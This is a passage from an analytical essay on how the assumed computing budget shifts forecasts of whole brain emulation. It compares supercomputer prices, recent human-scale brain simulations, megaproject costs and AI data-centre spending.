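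| AI Impacts, 2017 | 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ | $2.6 million | 2003 to 2058 | 15.5 | 2010 to 2064 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | $660,000 | 2060 | 7.5 | 2059 |

The $1,000 forecasts move by a decade or more, and the others by a few years at most. Moravec's essay and Grace's level 4 estimate both originally put the date in the 2020s because they required nearly the same number of operations per dollar. Grace's requirement was 10,000 times Moravec's, and her budget was 2,600 times his. At a common budget, his date is roughly a decade or more before hers.

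### Whether a first emulation would wait for a cheap machine

Moravec argued for a budget of $1,000 because he thought large computers had better uses. In 1998 the fastest machines cost tens of millions of dollars. He asked why anyone would use one to create a single artificial person when millions of natural ones were available cheaply and physicists had problems that only such a machine could solve.

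This argument is sound for routine labour but fails for a first emulation, because the sponsor would be paying for a discovery rather than an hour's work. Computer chess is a counterexample from Moravec's own history. It had enough prestige to attract the resources of major computer companies while most AI research was stuck on small machines. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, handled chess moves like a 3-million-MIPS computer, when a personal computer managed a little over 100 MIPS. Brain simulation has attracted large machines too, including the 14,000-chip supercomputer that the Fudan researchers used in 2024.

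A small computer budget would also be out of proportion to the cost of the scan. Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on mapping all the connections in a mouse brain, which estimated $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to check the traced wiring. A funder who had paid anything like that much would probably not wait a decade for a cheaper computer.

So a million-dollar date is a bad forecast of when the first emulation will be built, though it can serve as an upper limit. Grace used it this way when she wrote that she expected someone to build a human-level AI by the time it cost about a million dollars "at the latest".

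The date when emulation becomes cheap still matters because most of the economic effects depend on it. One emulation on a billion-dollar computer would have little effect on wages. Sandberg expects a dramatic economic shift if many emulations can run from the start. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly argue that, for AI, hourly cost is decisive for dangers that come from machines doing ordinary work in bulk but hardly matters for those that come from a single exceptional feat. Some consequences of emulation also depend little on cost. For instance, whether a copied person has legal rights would become a practical question with the first copy.

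### What a million dollars buys in 2026

For 2026, the roadmap's formulas predict that $1 million in 2007 dollars will buy 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS on the commodity trend and 7.5 × 10¹⁷ on the supercomputer trend. US consumer prices have risen by about 60% since 2007, so the equivalent budget today is about $1.6 million.

Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, is a reasonable test case. Nvidia doesn't publish a list price, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that year that chips of this generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000 each, $1.6 million buys about 46 chips. Each runs at about 75 teraflops with 32-bit numbers and 37 teraflops with 64-bit numbers.

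Those speeds exclude the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. Tensor cores are much faster at low precision, but updating the state of billions of synapses and compartments mostly doesn't involve multiplying matrices. The 64-bit figure is the fairest comparison with the supercomputer formula, because Roadrunner's Linpack score was for 64-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card shows how much the choice of chip matters. It went on sale in 2025 at $1,999, although shops have often charged more. It runs at about 105 teraflops with 32-bit numbers but only 1.6 teraflops with 64-bit numbers.

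| Source of the figure | FLOPS for $1 million in 2007 dollars |
|---|---|
| Roadmap, supercomputer formula | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| RTX 5090, 32-bit | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| B200, 32-bit | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Roadmap, commodity formula | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| B200, 64-bit | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| RTX 5090, 64-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The hardware figures are peak speeds, and the budget covers only the chips or cards themselves. A working system would deliver less.

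After 19 years, the more cautious forecast, the commodity formula, is still within a factor of two of what either chip offers in 64-bit arithmetic. The supercomputer formula is about 440 times too high for the B200 at 64 bits and nine times too high even for gaming cards at 32 bits. From Roadrunner to the B200, 64-bit speed per dollar rose about 165-fold after inflation, or tenfold every eight years, which is less than half the pace in the supercomputer formula. That formula was still close to Grace's hardware price in 2015, so most of its error seems to have arisen since then.

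Numerical precision now makes more difference than a tenfold change in budget. In 32-bit arithmetic, a dollar spent on gaming cards buys about 25 times as much speed as a dollar spent on B200s, while in 64-bit arithmetic the two are nearly equal. A small budget therefore buys much more speed if the brain model works with 32-bit numbers and can run across thousands of gaming cards.

The same card allows a rough check of the $1,000 forecasts. It performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2,000, so Moravec's requirement could be met in the 2020s for about twice his price. Six years after Kurzweil's date, his requirement of 10¹⁶ operations a second would still take about 95 cards, at a total cost of $190,000, or 190 times his budget.

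Level 4 needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS. If 64-bit speed per dollar starts at the B200's level and grows at Epoch AI's rate, a million 2007 dollars will buy that much in about 2042, the same year listed in the roadmap's commodity column. But Epoch AI's rate is for AI chips in general, and 64-bit speed has been growing more slowly. If 64-bit speed per dollar takes ten years to grow tenfold, the date moves back to about 2054. The date is about 2032 for gaming cards using 32-bit arithmetic, if their speed per dollar grows at Epoch AI's rate.

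## The fastest supercomputer as the budget

In May 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first supercomputer on the Top500 list to exceed 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the roadmap's requirement for a spiking model of a human brain (level 4). A forecast based on the fastest supercomputer would therefore date level 4 to 2022. With a budget of $1 million, and based on the B200's price for 64-bit performance, the date is 2042 or later. The dates differ by at least twenty years because Frontier cost about $600 million.

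The unstated budget in such a forecast is whatever a government or a company is then willing to pay for its largest computer.

### What the largest machines have cost

The prices of nine computers that have led the Top500 list show how much that sum has changed. The prices come from the buyers' announcements or from press reports of the time, and the last column gives speed divided by price.

| First led the list | Machine | Linpack speed, petaflops | Reported price | Millions of FLOPS per dollar |
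|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Roadrunner, US | 1.03 | $100 million | 10 |
| November 2010 | Tianhe-1A, China | 2.57 | $88 million | 29 |
| November 2012 | Titan, US | 17.6 | $97 million | 180 |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2, China | 33.9 | $390 million | 87 |
| June 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight, China | 93 | $270 million | 340 |
| June 2018 | Summit, US | 122 | $200 million | 610 |
| June 2020 | Fugaku, Japan | 416 | $1.2 billion | 350 |
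| June 2022 | Frontier, US | 1,102 | $600 million | 1,800 |
| November 2024 | El Capitan, US | 1,742 | $600 million | 2,900 |

The speed of the fastest supercomputer rose about 1,700-fold from Roadrunner to El Capitan. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 280, and higher spending on the machine accounts for the remaining factor of six (four after adjusting for inflation).

The price also varies widely between successive record holders. Tianhe-2 took first place from Titan after seven months, with twice the speed at four times the price. Some of the variation comes from what each price covers. Titan reused its predecessor's cabinets, while TaihuLight's price includes its building and Fugaku's includes the design of a new processor. Even so, a forecaster who writes "the fastest supercomputer" has chosen a budget somewhere between $88 million and $1.2 billion. That range corresponds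 to more than six years of improvement at the rate Epoch AI measured.

Companies now outspend governments on the largest computers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the hardware in Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis to train AI models, cost about $7 billion. Most such clusters are not on the Top500 list, and their builders choose chips for speed in low-precision arithmetic. Counting them would raise the implied budget to about 70 times the cost of Roadrunner.

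These prices also allow a test of the roadmap's supercomputer formula against actual spending. For $600 million, the formula gives a date of about 2016 for 10¹⁸ FLOPS, six years before Frontier reached that speed. If level 4 needs 10¹⁹ FLOPS, the product of its own inputs, no machine in the table is fast enough.

### Time on somebody else's machine

Sandberg and Bostrom looked at ranked machines for a practical reason. They argued in the roadmap that an emulation project would be a major research undertaking, that neuroscientists were already using several of the top computers, and that the project could share the full cost with other users. The sponsor would then have to win time on a computer that somebody else bought for nuclear weapons research or climate modeling, rather than find $600 million to buy one.

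Brain simulation has worked this way, and the large supercomputer runs described below all used machines built for wider purposes. But each project gets only a limited share of the time on a shared machine. The US Department of Energy gives out much of the time on its largest machines through an annual competition called INCITE, which counts awards in node-hours (a node is one of the thousands of linked computers inside the machine). A million node-hours on Frontier would be a large award, but Frontier has about 9,400 nodes, so this is roughly four and a half days of the whole machine.

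If Frontier's $600 million price is spread over five years of use, four and a half days are worth about $1.5 million. A research group that wins that much time therefore has a budget close to that of the million-dollar machine, but uses it at Frontier's full speed over a few days instead of slowly over several years.

A short burst of computing might be enough for a first emulation. A team could save the state of the model when its time ran out and resume when it was next awarded time. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run close to real time, with limited computing restricting how long they ran. But the Fudan researchers reported a slowdown factor of 119 for their busiest simulation, and at that rate four and a half days of computing yields only about 54 minutes of simulated life. That could be long enough for a demonstration, but not for an emulation meant to hold a job or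 learn a language.

Getting a whole supercomputer is harder than getting a share of one. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, tested their software on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The rules of CINECA, which runs Leonardo, limited them to 256 nodes with 1,024 graphics chips (GPUs). To estimate memory use and set-up time at larger sizes, they had four processes each build its share of a large network without the rest of it. They project, from a memory calculation rather than a run, that their method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a German exascale machine.

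Teams that got most of a machine tended to have special circumstances. In 2009, an IBM group used every node of Dawn, a new computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to Berkeley Lab, a partner in the work, the runs also helped Livermore find faults in the machine's hardware and software. The team behind the most recent human-scale run had an even closer connection to its machine, because the paper's corresponding author is the supercomputer's chief designer and directs the centre that houses it. Neither arrangement would give an emulation project the machine for months at a time. That would require the owner to make emulation one of the machine's main purposes, which comes close to buying a computer for it.

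### Two forecasts that waited for an exaflops

IBM's work on the Dawn supercomputer produced the clearest projection of this type. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulation of about a billion simple spiking neurons with ten trillion synapses, somewhat more than a cat's cortex contains. Dawn had 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, and the model filled nearly all of that memory. Dharmendra Modha, who led the group, told TechNewsWorld that this was the best they could achieve with the supercomputing resources available. The size of the computer therefore determined which animal they matched. The press called the run "near real-time", though it was hundreds of times slower than a living brain.

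The group then placed its result on a chart of Top500 speeds and extended the trend. Simulating a human-scale cortex in real time would need more than an exaflops (10¹⁸ FLOPS) and about 4 petabytes of memory, which the trend reached in about 2019. The forecast did not include a price for the machine. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* quoted the paper's conclusion that, with further progress in supercomputing, such simulations "appear inevitable".

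In 2019 the fastest computer on the list, Summit, had about a seventh of the required speed. Frontier passed both the speed and memory thresholds in 2022, so the hardware forecast was only three years too early, a small error for this field. The forecast also included a real-time simulation of a human-scale cortex, which no published run has yet achieved.

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, wanted each neuron modelled in far more detail, and he called IBM's announcement a hoax. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years. By 2012, the plan for what became the European Union's Human Brain Project had moved the date for a cell-by-cell model of a human brain to 2023. The plan called for a machine with a speed of about one exaflops and about 100 petabytes of memory.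 Frontier reached that speed on time but has only about 9 petabytes of memory, and the project ended in 2023 without producing the model.

Oddly, both forecasts required the same exaflops. IBM's neurons were close to the roadmap's level 4, which needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS to run in real time, while Markram's were closer to level 5, which needs 10²². On the roadmap's figures, an exascale machine would take nearly three hours to simulate one second of a level 5 brain. That could be acceptable if Markram's plan was meant for research, but then his date and IBM's refer to very different achievements.

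Exascale was the next milestone in supercomputing when both groups wrote. A forecaster who starts from the machine can usually make a human brain fit on it by adjusting the level of detail or slowing the simulation. This is a weakness of the method, because the computing requirement is supposed to come from biology.

### Meeting a cheap forecast with an expensive machine

The implied budget can also change after the forecast is made. Rathi counted Kurzweil's forecast about $1,000 of computing as met by the supercomputer Fugaku. This raised the budget a millionfold, which is equivalent to twenty years of progress on Kurzweil's own trend.

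Rathi also rounds Fugaku's theoretical peak of 488 petaflops up to "around 10¹⁸", which makes the margin look larger. When researchers ran a detailed model of a mouse cortex on Fugaku in 2025, they estimated that the machine sustained 7.31 petaflops, a little below even Kurzweil's lower requirement of 10¹⁶ FLOPS.

The roadmap's level 4 date of 2019 would likewise look only three years early if compared with Frontier's arrival in 2022. But that date assumed a budget of $1 million, and Frontier cost 600 times as much.

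### What the largest machines have run

The size of a brain simulation means little without knowing how much slower than real time it ran. The roadmap's list of simulations includes an extreme case. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and a thousand trillion synapses, counts on the scale of a human brain, using a cluster of 27 processors that a single department could afford. Each simulated second took 50 days.

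| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 27-processor cluster | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 50 days |
| IBM, 2012 | Sequoia | 530 billion | 100 trillion | About 26 minutes |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | About 32 seconds |
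| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported |

In 2012, IBM ran a simulation with about six times as many neurons as a human brain. It ran on the world's fastest supercomputer, according to a news item forwarded by Leitl (2012) in *human-scale neural network simulation*. The simulated neurons were those of a chip design IBM was developing, so the run tested the chip's architecture more than any theory of the brain.

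*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives three slowdown factors for the Fudan simulation, called the Digital Brain. One simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired seven times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 firings a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. The simulation slows down as neurons fire more often because more messages pass between chips.

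About 69 billion of the model's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, where each has an average of 100 synaptic inputs, compared with 1,000 in the cortex. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a real neuron can have as many as 10,000. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a companion paper on the same platform, puts the total number of synapses in an adult brain at a thousand trillion. By that count, the model has under 5% of the synapses in an adult brain.

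Adding the missing synapses would be expensive. Lu and colleagues estimate from their tests that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times the hardware. That would be about 126,000 of their GPUs, and the model would still run slower than real time. A computing centre in eastern China supported the simulation, but neither the centre nor the researchers seem to have published the machine's price.

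The mouse cortex model run on Fugaku is much more detailed, with each neuron divided into many compartments, as at the roadmap's level 5. It is also the only one of the three recent runs on a machine with a well-known price. The researchers used 145,728 of Fugaku's nearly 159,000 nodes, and press reports say the simulation ran about 32 times slower than real time. A human brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 3,800 times as many synapses as this model. If cost rises in proportion, simulating a human brain at the same detail and speed would take about $4.6 trillion worth of Fugakus, or more than $500 billion at El Capitan's price per FLOPS. This is a crude way to scale up, but a better method would have to lower the estimate by a factor of hundreds to bring it near what any government has paid for a computer.

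The newest run is the largest of the three. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, an exascale machine in Shenzhen. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Feng and colleagues report that the main computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds as they increased the model size and the number of nodes together, but they don't say how much brain activity this covered, so readers can't calculate a slowdown factor from the paper. LineShine has no published price either, so the record-holding simulation provides neither the price nor the speed that a budget-based forecast needs.

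### Benchmark speed and simulation speed

CerebroSim reports a sustained speed of 24.44 petaflops over the run. Each LineShine node has a peak of 120.6 teraflops, so the nodes in use had a theoretical peak of about 2,220 petaflops. The simulation reached 1.1% of that. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku reached about 1.7% of that machine's best Linpack speed.

The percentages are low because a spiking model spends most of its time fetching data and does little arithmetic, not because the programming is careless. Linpack solves a large set of linear equations, and the processor can use each number many times once it has fetched it from memory. In a spiking model, the processor looks up the synapses each spike affects and, for each synapse, makes a small change to a neuron stored somewhere else.

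Short messages also waste capacity on the network between nodes. Feng and colleagues found that the average message in their simulation was only 357 bytes long, while supercomputer links approach full speed with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent separately, messages that short would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. Much of CerebroSim is a scheme for bundling them. Because signals in a real brain take time to travel, the computer can send a spike early and do other work during the transfer. This improved performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard methods.

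Gains of that size help, but they are far too small to close a gap of 60 to 90 times. Using a smaller machine doesn't avoid the slowdown either. Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with about 4 million neurons, on 32 GPUs, and the model ran about 15 times slower than real time.

The roadmap's requirements count operations that the model has to perform, so the fair comparison is with sustained speed. Since Roadrunner, the top Linpack speed has grown tenfold about every five years, so a forecaster who reads a date off the Top500 chart should add nine or ten years if the simulation will achieve only 1 or 2% of the listed speed. By sustained speed, Frontier didn't meet the level 4 requirement in 2022, and LineShine, at 24 petaflops, is still about 40 times short of it.

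FLOPS are a poor measure of work that consists mainly of moving data. For the same money, designers could build a machine with more memory bandwidth and less arithmetic capacity, which might simulate brains well but rank low on the Top500 list. In that case, the list would be the wrong basis for projecting the date of whole brain emulation.

### Brains drawn at random

Zanichelli and colleagues describe GPU simulations approaching human-brain scale as feasibility studies. The simulations test whether a computer can handle that many neurons and synapses. An emulation has to reproduce the connections of one particular brain. Nobody has mapped those connections in a human, so the simulations use statistically generated ones.

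The Digital Brain comes closest to modelling an individual, since Lu and colleagues based it on MRI scans of their corresponding author. The scans divide his brain into about 24,000 small cubes called voxels. In the model, a voxel holds from about 100,000 neurons on average in the brainstem to more than 40 million in the cerebellum. A form of MRI that tracks water moving along nerve fibres estimates how strongly each pair of voxels is connected. Only 0.72% of pairs have any measured connection, which leaves about 4 million connection strengths. The program uses these as probabilities when it assigns trillions of synapses to individual neurons. Running it again with different random choices would produce a different brain that fitted the scans equally well.

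Lu and colleagues tuned the model until its simulated MRI signal followed the real one, with an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. This correlation was measured against the same signal used for tuning. When the model processed pictures, with only the visual input region fitted to the new data, the correlation averaged 0.53 over the whole brain. They fitted a version with 200 million neurons, then drew the settings for all 86 billion from the resulting distributions. They say that matching MRI signals is limited evidence of the model's value to neuroscience.

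Neither this model nor CerebroSim can learn, because the strengths of their synapses never change. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation without learning would probably be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories. Adding learning would require more computation and more traffic to memory, which is already the slowest part.

Random wiring also saves memory in a way that an emulation can't. A computer's random numbers come from a formula, so the same starting value, or seed, always gives the same sequence. Feng and colleagues use this to avoid storing synapses. When a neuron fires, the program uses that neuron's seed to recreate its connections, delivers the spike and discards the connections. In a test on 144 nodes covering 0.78% of the brain, this technique and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Feng and colleagues don't say whether the full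 run used the technique.

Izhikevich's simulation, which ran on 27 processors, also regenerated its synapses from a seed instead of storing them, and Sandberg and Bostrom judged his model "rather ill suited for brain emulation" for that reason. A particular person's synapses are the product of growth and experience, so no seed will regenerate them. An emulation has to store them as measured and update them as the person learns. A supercomputer that can simulate 100 trillion random synapses may therefore have too little memory to store a real person's 100 trillion.

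## The national megaproject as the budget

The megaproject budget assumes that a state or a very large company wants one working emulation. If no existing supercomputer can hold one person's synapses, this sponsor can afford to order one that can. This budget gives the earliest dates in the forecasts.

Sandberg and Bostrom set this budget at a billion dollars and called it a "Manhattan project", though the real Manhattan Project cost more than twenty times as much after adjusting for inflation.

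### What past megaprojects cost

The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion between 1942 and the end of 1945. NASA told Congress in 1973 that the Apollo programme had cost $25.4 billion. The US National Human Genome Research Institute puts the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

The table adjusts these sums for US consumer prices. The roadmap's formulas use 2007 or 2008 dollars, so the last two columns take $1 billion in 2007 dollars as the baseline and show how many years earlier the projected date would be with each larger sum.

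| Project | Cost in 2026 dollars | Cost in 2007 dollars | Further years removed, commodity trend | Further years removed, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | $6.5 billion | $4.1 billion | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Manhattan Project | $37 billion | $23 billion | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| Apollo | $255 billion | $160 billion | 14.0 | 8.2 |

On the commodity trend, a sponsor with the Manhattan Project's budget could afford a level 5 emulation in 2040, compared with 2049 for a sponsor with a billion dollars. The historical totals are inexact, because narrower definitions of the Apollo program and different price indices give lower figures. But halving any of these sums delays the date by less than two years.

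What these projects bought matters more than their total cost. Sequencing the human genome took only a small part of the Human Genome Project's budget, and the rest paid for maps, other organisms, new technology and work on ethics. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% on Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. A government will evidently put most of a crash programme's money into hardware if it believes that hardware is the obstacle. In brain emulation the obstacle may be the scan, in which case the computer would get a smaller share of the budget.

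### What brain research has received

The European Union's Human Brain Project is the closest any government has come to funding a simulated human brain on this scale. In 2013 the EU announced a ten-year plan costing about €1.2 billion, of which the European Commission would pay roughly half. When the project closed in 2023, it had received about €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

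Little of that went to computers. The main computing item was about €50 million, or 8% of what the project received, for processing and storage at five national supercomputing centres that other researchers also used. That is roughly $60 million, less than China paid for Tianhe-1A, the cheapest of the nine record-holding supercomputers whose prices are given earlier.

A forecaster in 2013 who used the announced €1.2 billion as B would have overstated the computing budget by a factor of 24. Under the roadmap's two trends, this error would have made the projected date five to nine years too early.

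Neuroscientists also disagreed about what the money should be used for. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project, partly because they thought its plan was too narrow. The project then changed its leadership and put more effort into shared tools and data.

The American counterpart, the BRAIN Initiative, funds better ways to record and map brains. An emulation project would need these, but emulation was never the initiative's goal. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the initiative's annual budget fell from $680 million to $402 million in 2024 and to $321 million in 2025. At that rate, the entire initiative would take about three years to spend a billion dollars and more than a century to spend as much as the Manhattan Project did.

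*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the longer report, estimates that the world spent roughly $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades. This must rest on a narrow definition of basic neuroscience, because the BRAIN Initiative alone spent more than that in 2023. Even so, the figure is much too high for brain emulation alone. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the field's objectives. If each costs $200,000 a year to employ and equip, a generous assumption for academic science, the total is at most $100 million a year.

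*At a glance* also lists what larger sums could pay for: an insect-scale emulation project at $100 million and up, a mouse project at $1 billion and up, and human emulation at more than $10 billion. Human emulation would come "in about a decade or more", backed by a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies. Its budget would be at least 100 times current spending on emulation.

### A date that depends on a decision

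Sandberg's 2014 model sets four conditions for emulation, one of which is that a project with enough money exists. The simulation, however, always includes a funded project. It draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, giving each tenfold range equal weight, so a third of its scenarios have more than $100 million for the computer. The budget does not depend on the year or on what neuroscientists have achieved by then. Sandberg says real funding data could improve this part of the model.

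A megaproject date is conditional on funding. "2030 on a billion dollars" means that an emulation could run in 2030 if some government or company has by then decided to spend a billion dollars on the computer, and none has yet. Even announced money may not go to emulation. The Human Brain Project received only about half of its announced funding, and most of that went to other work.

However, the delay is limited if nobody decides to spend a billion dollars on computing. Suppose the largest computing budget on offer stays near the Human Brain Project's $60 million, about a seventeenth of that sum. At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI measured, cheaper hardware would make up the difference in about seven years.

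One reply to the objection is that sponsors would be willing to pay more once an animal emulation worked. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that validated emulations of worms, fish larvae and flies would help justify the large investments that mammalian brains require. This reply is stronger in hardware-limited scenarios, the only ones in which the computer budget affects the arrival date. Sandberg expects these to begin with a long period in which small animal models show that emulation works while human-scale hardware remains out of reach, so sponsors would see the evidence before they had to decide. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, the breakthrough could come suddenly, but by then the computer would probably be cheap enough to buy without a megaproject.

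Schons, who led the 2025 report, makes his own forecast conditional in the same way. He thinks a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years, given around $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic, and his error bars include ten times the cost and 20 to 50 more years for the human model. He also expects the first models to combine data from many individuals into a generic brain, which would not count as a whole brain emulation.

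History only partly supports the reply. President Roosevelt approved about $500 million for the atomic bomb in late December 1942, a few weeks after Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. A small demonstration seems to have released a large budget, although fear of a German bomb would have been a strong motive without it. But Congress began funding the Human Genome Project in 1990, five years before anyone had sequenced the genome of even a free-living bacterium. The Human Brain Project also won its funding without a working animal emulation.

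A successful fly emulation would make it easier to argue for emulating a mouse. It is much less clear whether that success would persuade a government to spend tens of billions on emulating a human, because the government would still need a reason to want a human emulation.

### How AI companies changed the scale

When Sandberg capped his budgets at a billion dollars, that was a high price for a computer. AI companies now spend far more on single sites. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, planned to reach a gigawatt of power in 2026, would cost about $32 billion. That is nearly the cost of the Manhattan Project, or five times that of the Human Genome Project, and Abilene is one of several such sites. In the roadmap's terms, the cost is $20 billion. Compared with a budget of $1 billion, that brings the date forward by 8.3 years on the commodity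 trend or 4.8 years on the supercomputer trend.

This spending proves that private firms can finance a machine of that size, but not that any of them would do so for an emulation. The companies expect to sell what their data centres produce, and one data centre can serve millions of customers. A first emulation would be one simulated person whose hardware cost hundreds of times more per hour than a well-paid human worker.

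But the data centres exist regardless of interest in emulation, and a sponsor can try to rent one, so it is useful to ask how much of a large AI cluster one emulation would occupy.

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out the requirements of two human-scale models. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single point that accumulates charge, leaks some of it and fires at a threshold. The richer model divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen after use. They concluded that emulating a human brain with the richer model would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

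They credit Colossus with more than 100 exaflops of 16-bit arithmetic. That figure includes the tensor cores, which are mostly useless for updating synapses. The H100's ordinary circuits reach about 0.13 petaflops at 16 bits, so 100,000 chips provide about 13 exaflops. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the human-scale requirement at about 10 exaflops and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Colossus had 8 petabytes of memory on its chips, so it would meet both requirements, but only if the simulation ran near the chips' peak speed.

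That condition is doubtful, given that recent brain simulations achieved 1 or 2% of their machines' rated speed. Zanichelli and colleagues say that their figures describe a theoretical load, not an upper bound. The richer model still leaves out glial cells, the brain's slower chemical signals and long-term learning. The estimate also excludes the computing needed to fit the model to the data beforehand, which may be substantial.

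### From 100,000 chips to 20,000

An estimate posted on an online forum in 2026 arrives at a smaller machine of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as its central figure. (An H100-equivalent is whatever amount of newer or older hardware matches one H100.) Its author wrote it with an AI model, which produced most of the appendix containing the derivation, so it needs checking against the 2025 report. The steps are:

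1. The five-compartment model needs 14 exaflops and 2.7 petabytes of memory. This agrees with the rounded figures in the report's web edition.
2. Long-term learning roughly doubles both, to about 30 exaflops and 5 petabytes. The report gives no figure to compare this with.
3. The program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, instead of at every time step. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50. The report is more hopeful, and expects savings of several orders of magnitude.
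4. Storing much of the data as 16-bit numbers reduces the memory to about 3.5 petabytes.
5. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes fill about 44,000 chips, which the author rounds to 40,000. Discarding the weakest synapses, between half and nine-tenths of the total, brings the number down towards 10,000.

Dividing the report's 1 to 3 petabytes directly by 80 gigabytes per chip gives 12,500 to 37,500 chips, which is consistent with the upper part of this range. If the variables that record learning need 32-bit precision, as the author concedes they might, the total rises to about 56,000.

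The lower end is harder to accept for an emulation because Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal brain emulation to have an accurate and complete wiring diagram, and a program that deletes most of a person's synapses doesn't have one. The author admits that nobody has validated such pruning in detailed brain simulations.

Schons also estimates that emulating a human brain would take 20,000 GPUs, but assumes the simplest possible neurons. The two estimates can agree because a somewhat more detailed neuron adds little to the price. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second. Even at the top of that range, 86 billion neurons need only 0.34 exaflops, about 3% of the requirement. Synapses account for nearly all the rest.

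The estimate depends on step 3. A program that updates every synapse at every step must read 1 to 3 petabytes of memory 10,000 times a second. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so this would take 3 to 9 million chips. Careful programming might reduce that number, perhaps tenfold, by keeping some of the data close to the processor. Updating synapses only when neurons spike also saves work, but according to the report, the savings shrink in dense, busy networks because tracking the spikes adds work of its own, and most simulation software for graphics chips still lacks the feature.

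### What that costs, and at which level

Epoch AI estimated that Colossus cost $7 billion once it had grown to about 200,000 chips. That is about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the networking and other hardware.

| How the program works | H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on spikes, drops most synapses | 10,000 | $350 million |
| Updates on spikes, keeps all synapses | 40,000 | $1.4 billion |
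| Updates everything at every step, limited only by arithmetic | 75,000 to 150,000 | $2.6 to $5.2 billion |
| Updates everything at every step, limited by reading memory | 3 to 9 million | $100 to $300 billion |

The roadmap's billion dollars is worth about $1.6 billion today. That is enough for the first two rows, so on these assumptions a megaproject could already afford the computer. The last row would need a budget the size of Apollo's. Software that nobody has yet run at this scale therefore changes the price about a hundredfold, far more than the gap between the roadmap's "Manhattan project" budget and the real project's cost.

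Running the emulation more slowly saves less money than the conversion formula suggests. A slower emulation needs less arithmetic, but its synapses take up the same amount of memory. In the first two rows, memory sets the number of chips, so the computer costs just as much to buy. Newer chips help more because each one holds more memory. About 12,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, with 288 gigabytes each, could store the same 3.5 petabytes.

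All of these prices are for emulation at roughly level 4, which models spiking neurons with a little extra detail. Five compartments in each of 86 billion neurons make 430 billion compartments, while the roadmap's level 5 has 10¹⁵, more than 2,000 times as many. Level 5 needs 10²² FLOPS, which at the H100's 32-bit speed takes about 150 million chips costing $5.2 trillion, the price of twenty Apollo programmes. Updating neurons only when they spike would save little computation at level 5, because the currents and voltages inside a detailed neuron change continuously. A sponsor whose budget matched the price of the Abilene site would have to wait about 13 years for hardware to improve enough for level 5, and level 6 would cost a thousand times as much as level 5.

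Renting the computer for level 4 may remove the need for a megaproject to buy it. Hardware worth $1.4 billion, spread over three years of constant use, costs about $53,000 an hour, or $39 million a month, before electricity, staff and the owner's profit. A month on 40,000 chips would then cost less than the Human Brain Project's main computing item.

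## What the assumed sum has to pay for

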